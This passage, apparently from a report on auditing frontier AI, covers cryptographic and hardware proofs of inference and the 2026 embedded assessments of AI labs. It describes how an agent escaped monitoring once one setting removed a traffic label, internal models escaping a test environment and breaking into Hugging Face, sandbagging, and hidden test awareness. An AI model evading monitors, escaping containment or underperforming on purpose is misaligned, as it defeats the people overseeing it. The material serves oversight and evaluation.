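|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference of Llama 2 7B | 183 kB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen models of about 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, on one GPU | 135 MiB | no |
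| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 18.8 MB | yes |

FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts that uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. The proofs are still expensive compared with the inference itself. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's cost at 71 to 93 times that of processing the prompt normally. A company could afford this for a few thousand test transcripts, but not easily for every customer.

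Proofs that don't hide the weights also use up the information budget. Each Sable proof reveals a few hundred randomly chosen encoded numbers from every column of weights. The encoding doubles the data so that any half of it determines the whole. Solberg calculates that users who pooled about 19,000 proofs could therefore solve for every weight, and recommends Sable only for open-weight models until it has a hiding layer. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

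The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. Sable's most likely next token matches that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Solberg reports that FlashProve's differs at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. If a developer serves the 16-bit model but proves the whole-number version, the proof doesn't cover the model that users get. The developer can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, which Solberg shows is possible at 79% to 109% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when generating text.

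Song proposes leaving the ordinary model unchanged and checking random samples of its computation, allowing for rounding. The largest complete test so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds. The argument that the method hides the weights is still incomplete. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work by a factor of about 6.6.

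Providers that can give up some secrecy can use checks that take less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all of a run's activations in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens a randomly chosen path through the network, which the client checks in 12 milliseconds. The client receives the weights along that path, so many checks would gradually reveal the model.

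All these systems were built to prove answers. For an interface that shows internals, the proof would also have to cover the displayed activation or the probe score calculated from it. This seems feasible, since Sable already commits to the intermediate numbers and the developer could open the ones it has shown. Proving one layer at a time might also suit an interface that shows only a few layers. *NanoZK* (2026) does this with proofs of about 3.6 kB for each attention or feed-forward part, whatever its width, so the size of a proof doesn't reveal the size of the layer. Its tests stopped at a width of 768.

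### Attesting to the hardware

Hardware attestation is much cheaper, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how a public agency could use it to show applicants that it had scored their proposals with the declared model:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software and settings loaded into it. The result is called the measurement.
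2. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the approved one, and confirms that the number is the one just sent, so nobody can replay an old report.
5. The enclave then signs each output along with hashes of the input and the model.

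For exposed inference, the approved software would include the interface, and the enclave would also sign the activations or scores. The ordinary model can run unchanged, with only the 10–20% delay, so attestation already works at model sizes that would strain a cryptographic prover. Song objects that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and firmware and on the absence of side channels, such as power use that varies with the data. It also ties the provider to particular chips, and Song points out that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

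### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that an activation is genuine, but not what it means. The blue team in the sandbagging game had genuine activations and still misjudged most of the models. Bicakci makes the same point about attestation, which shows that the declared model processed the declared input, but not that its decision was fair or right.

Proofs can make a developer's tools harder to manipulate. If the developer commits to a deception probe before an audit and proves that it computed each score with that probe, it can't switch to a more flattering one after a bad result. The examiner still needs other evidence that the probe detects deception.

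A proof of inference also covers only the run it was made for. It doesn't show what the model would do with another prompt or how the developer trained it. Proofs of training are a separate technology. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that just committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

Finally, a developer can decline to prove an inconvenient run. In some systems, even an honest developer sometimes can't prove a run because the whole-number model and the served model disagree. Song shows that these failures can leak information about the hidden activations, because whether they happen depends on those activations. They also give a dishonest developer an excuse for withholding a proof. An examiner should therefore fix the list of prompts in advance and count every missing proof.

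## Who gets which access in 2026

In 2026, developers of closed models gave outsiders deeper access mainly by inviting a few vetted people into their offices. Most outside evaluators had previously tested models over the internet. METR still evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet in June, including a version without the usual guardrails. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post it published.

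A broader exercise earlier in the year covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

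### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting removed that label, so the agent escaped monitoring. The flaw was in the software around the model, so nobody could have found it by studying the model's activations.

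The second assessment followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. About 10% of the models' activity was missing from the transcripts. Even though they were working inside the company, the investigators couldn't query the model involved, which ordinary customers can do with a released model.

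In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". According to Charnock and colleagues, the team would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in mid-October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that Anthropic had begun giving METR researchers employee-level access to its systems. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. The assessment has raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models autonomously, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

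### What OpenAI opened in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and discussions with the staff responsible. Much of this belongs to the training record, which a developer exposing only inference would keep secret.

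| Assessor | Task | What OpenAI opens | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some staff | six people, four months |
| Goodfire | monitor and debug training runs | model internals | embedded interpretability researchers |
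| METR | look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed | checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | two assessments, the second on monitoring |
| Transluce | judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | a handful of models with raw reasoning, unpublished tests, past transcripts, safety documents | six weeks from early December |

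Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, so its work is the closest to the methods discussed in earlier sections. It is also the least like an independent audit, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but notes a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy the company for over $5 billion.

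Apollo will use its access to the training record to assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with only inference access could help assess the second and fourth. Assessing the first requires training data and checkpoints, and assessing the third requires logs of what the models did inside the company.

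The assessors work at OpenAI in a secure environment, so OpenAI doesn't have to send them the weights. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power, and approves each team member after checking for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also has rules on cooling-off periods, which in other industries limit how soon an inspector can take a job with a company they inspected or its competitors.

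### Who can redact the findings

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

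Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in one of them, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public. The restriction on publishing is serious because the Hugging Face break-in involved internal models.

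The right to describe a redaction means readers can learn that OpenAI removed evidence for a claim and lower their confidence in that claim, but they can't judge how good the evidence was. A numerical result from an interface could be easier to check because other users could repeat the query.

### Is it employee-level access?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessments have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She considers staff interviews important because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

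Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, and the ones most important for checking its safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. The published terms support him, since an employee doing similar work wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. The assessments still have some value. For example, Apollo can investigate training incentives without Slack, but may find it harder to learn which problems the staff already knew about.

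In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's programme will create meaningful oversight. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### A few people who see much, or many who see little

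Embedded assessments and exposed inference open different secrets to different people:

| | Embedded assessment | Exposed inference |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | parts of the training record, internal systems and staff, sometimes activations | activations, or results computed from them |
| Number of researchers | a small team per assessor | as many as the developer admits |
| Independence | the developer approves people and can redact reports | users publish what they like, but the developer runs the instrument |
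| Reproducibility | only a team with the same access can repeat the work | any user can repeat an experiment while that version of the model is available |
| Main risk of leaks | know-how that evaluators remember | bulk data for copying the model |

**Depth** of access matters most for explaining why a model behaves as it does. An embedded evaluator with access to both activations and training data could have traced Claude Opus 4.6's language switching to the faulty examples without asking the developer to search for them.

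**The number of researchers** affects which mistakes they catch. The small blue team in the sandbagging game misjudged most of the models. With an interface, dozens of teams could have tried different probes and compared results. Embedded programmes can't easily grow that large. Charnock and colleagues point out that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and that those that are may have to take staff away from other evaluations.

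**Independence** is limited in both arrangements. An embedded evaluator depends on the developer for every extra document and may grow too close to its staff over a long stay. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who aren't embedded periodically review the findings. Users of an interface don't need the developer's approval to publish, but they may have to rely on the developer's probes and verbalisers. Embedded evaluators could reduce that problem by checking those tools and their training data from inside the company.

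The interface is better for **reproducibility**. Other scientists can't rerun METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face incident because they don't have the transcripts. With an interface, a second group could send the same prompts and apply the same probe, as long as the developer kept the old version of the model running. The second group could also send new prompts to test whether the first group's result holds more widely.

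Some **leaks** happen through memory. An evaluator who has read the training code can remember a useful setting or filter, such as OLMo 2's two-star rule for code. Download limits can't contain a detail short enough to fit in a sentence, so developers can only choose evaluators carefully, restrict what they see, and delay their move to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues add that employees face weaker restrictions in some respects, because they may be able to join a competitor immediately.

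An interface reveals less of this know-how, but it can send out enough data for someone to imitate the model. To serve many people, it also has to work over the internet. Charnock and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a remote evaluator's credentials might use them to attack the model, and that interfaces to its internals increase this risk. When people work on a developer's premises, the developer can supervise them and keep the data on its own devices.

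Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, for example to keep their test questions from the developer. A team working on the developer's laptops has this problem, and so does someone who sends prompts to the developer's server. In either case, an enclave could protect both the evaluator and the developer.

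### Apollo and AVERI on activations

In May, before the September pledges, Apollo Research and AVERI argued that outside evaluators need activations as well as answers. Their joint proposal, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), starts from the evidence that models recognise tests without writing so. Evaluators who see only outputs, it argues, must now assume that this awareness is always present and affects their results. It makes three demands:

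1. Evaluators should at minimum get raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations from the middle of the model.
2. Companies that steer their own models during tests should offer outside evaluators the steerable endpoints described earlier.
3. Outside evaluators should get any kind of access that the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

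The third demand shifts the burden of proof to the company, which would have to justify each refusal. On its own, this demand would leave a loophole, because a company that never examined its model's activations wouldn't have to show them to anyone else. The first demand closes the loophole by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on what the company does internally.

Apollo and AVERI also argue that training can remove signs of a bad goal from a model's answers more easily than from its activations. This is plausible, and the findings about unspoken test awareness support it. However, probes have done poorly against models trained to lie, so access to activations would let evaluators look for hidden goals but not reliably find them.

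Apollo has since broadened its position. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. This reasoning supports giving evaluators access to the training record and the company's internal practices as well as inference.

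### Developers and advocates of open models

Developers accept outside assessment in principle but want to control how it works. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the four areas and seven principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a safety claim was false. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because a company's own teams know its systems best.

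Charnock and colleagues describe developers' other worries, including that evaluators might overhear trade secrets unrelated to their task. A court could also order an evaluator to hand over its records, as happened when the bank Capital One had to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by refusing to take part.

Apollo Research offers developers a compromise: an independent evaluator examines the sensitive internals and reports only its conclusion. This is similar to an interface that returns a probe score instead of the activations, except that a person does the filtering. This compromise protects trade secrets well, but the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement.

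Michaelov and colleagues say that scientists who want to study models in general often need open weights and, for some questions, open training data and code. An embedded team might answer such a question about one model, but other scientists couldn't check the answer or build on the data. Researchers can do both with Olmo 3, but their findings may not hold for a much stronger closed model. Transluce likewise says its own pilot can't replace other forms of public transparency.

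### What the European code requires

The European Union has the most specific rules on access to model internals. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, among other duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

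According to Apollo Research's summary, Appendix 3.4 of the code covers a company's in-house evaluators, whose adequate access includes the model's reasoning and, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and logits. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement in Appendix 3.5 that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

The code therefore mentions activations, gradients and logits, but it doesn't give every outside evaluator a clear right to them. The words "as appropriate" let a company decide that a particular test doesn't need them. The code also doesn't define in practical terms what access is appropriate for outsiders, which the levels AL1 to AL3 were meant to do. Apollo and AVERI want official guidelines to define state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5. If those guidelines included activations by default, a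 signatory would find it much harder to offer an evaluator only text.

### American laws and commitments

American rules have so far focused on reports and audits. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess such risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The passages that Charnock and colleagues quote from these laws don't mention activations, gradients or logits. An auditor could check whether a company followed its published safety framework without examining the model's internals.

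Apollo and AVERI suggest using government purchasing instead. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 provides for standard ways of evaluating AI that the government buys, and the two organizations want these to include deeper access for high-stakes uses. A company that wanted a government contract for such uses would then have a commercial reason to open its model's internals, even if no law required it to do so for other customers.

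OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.
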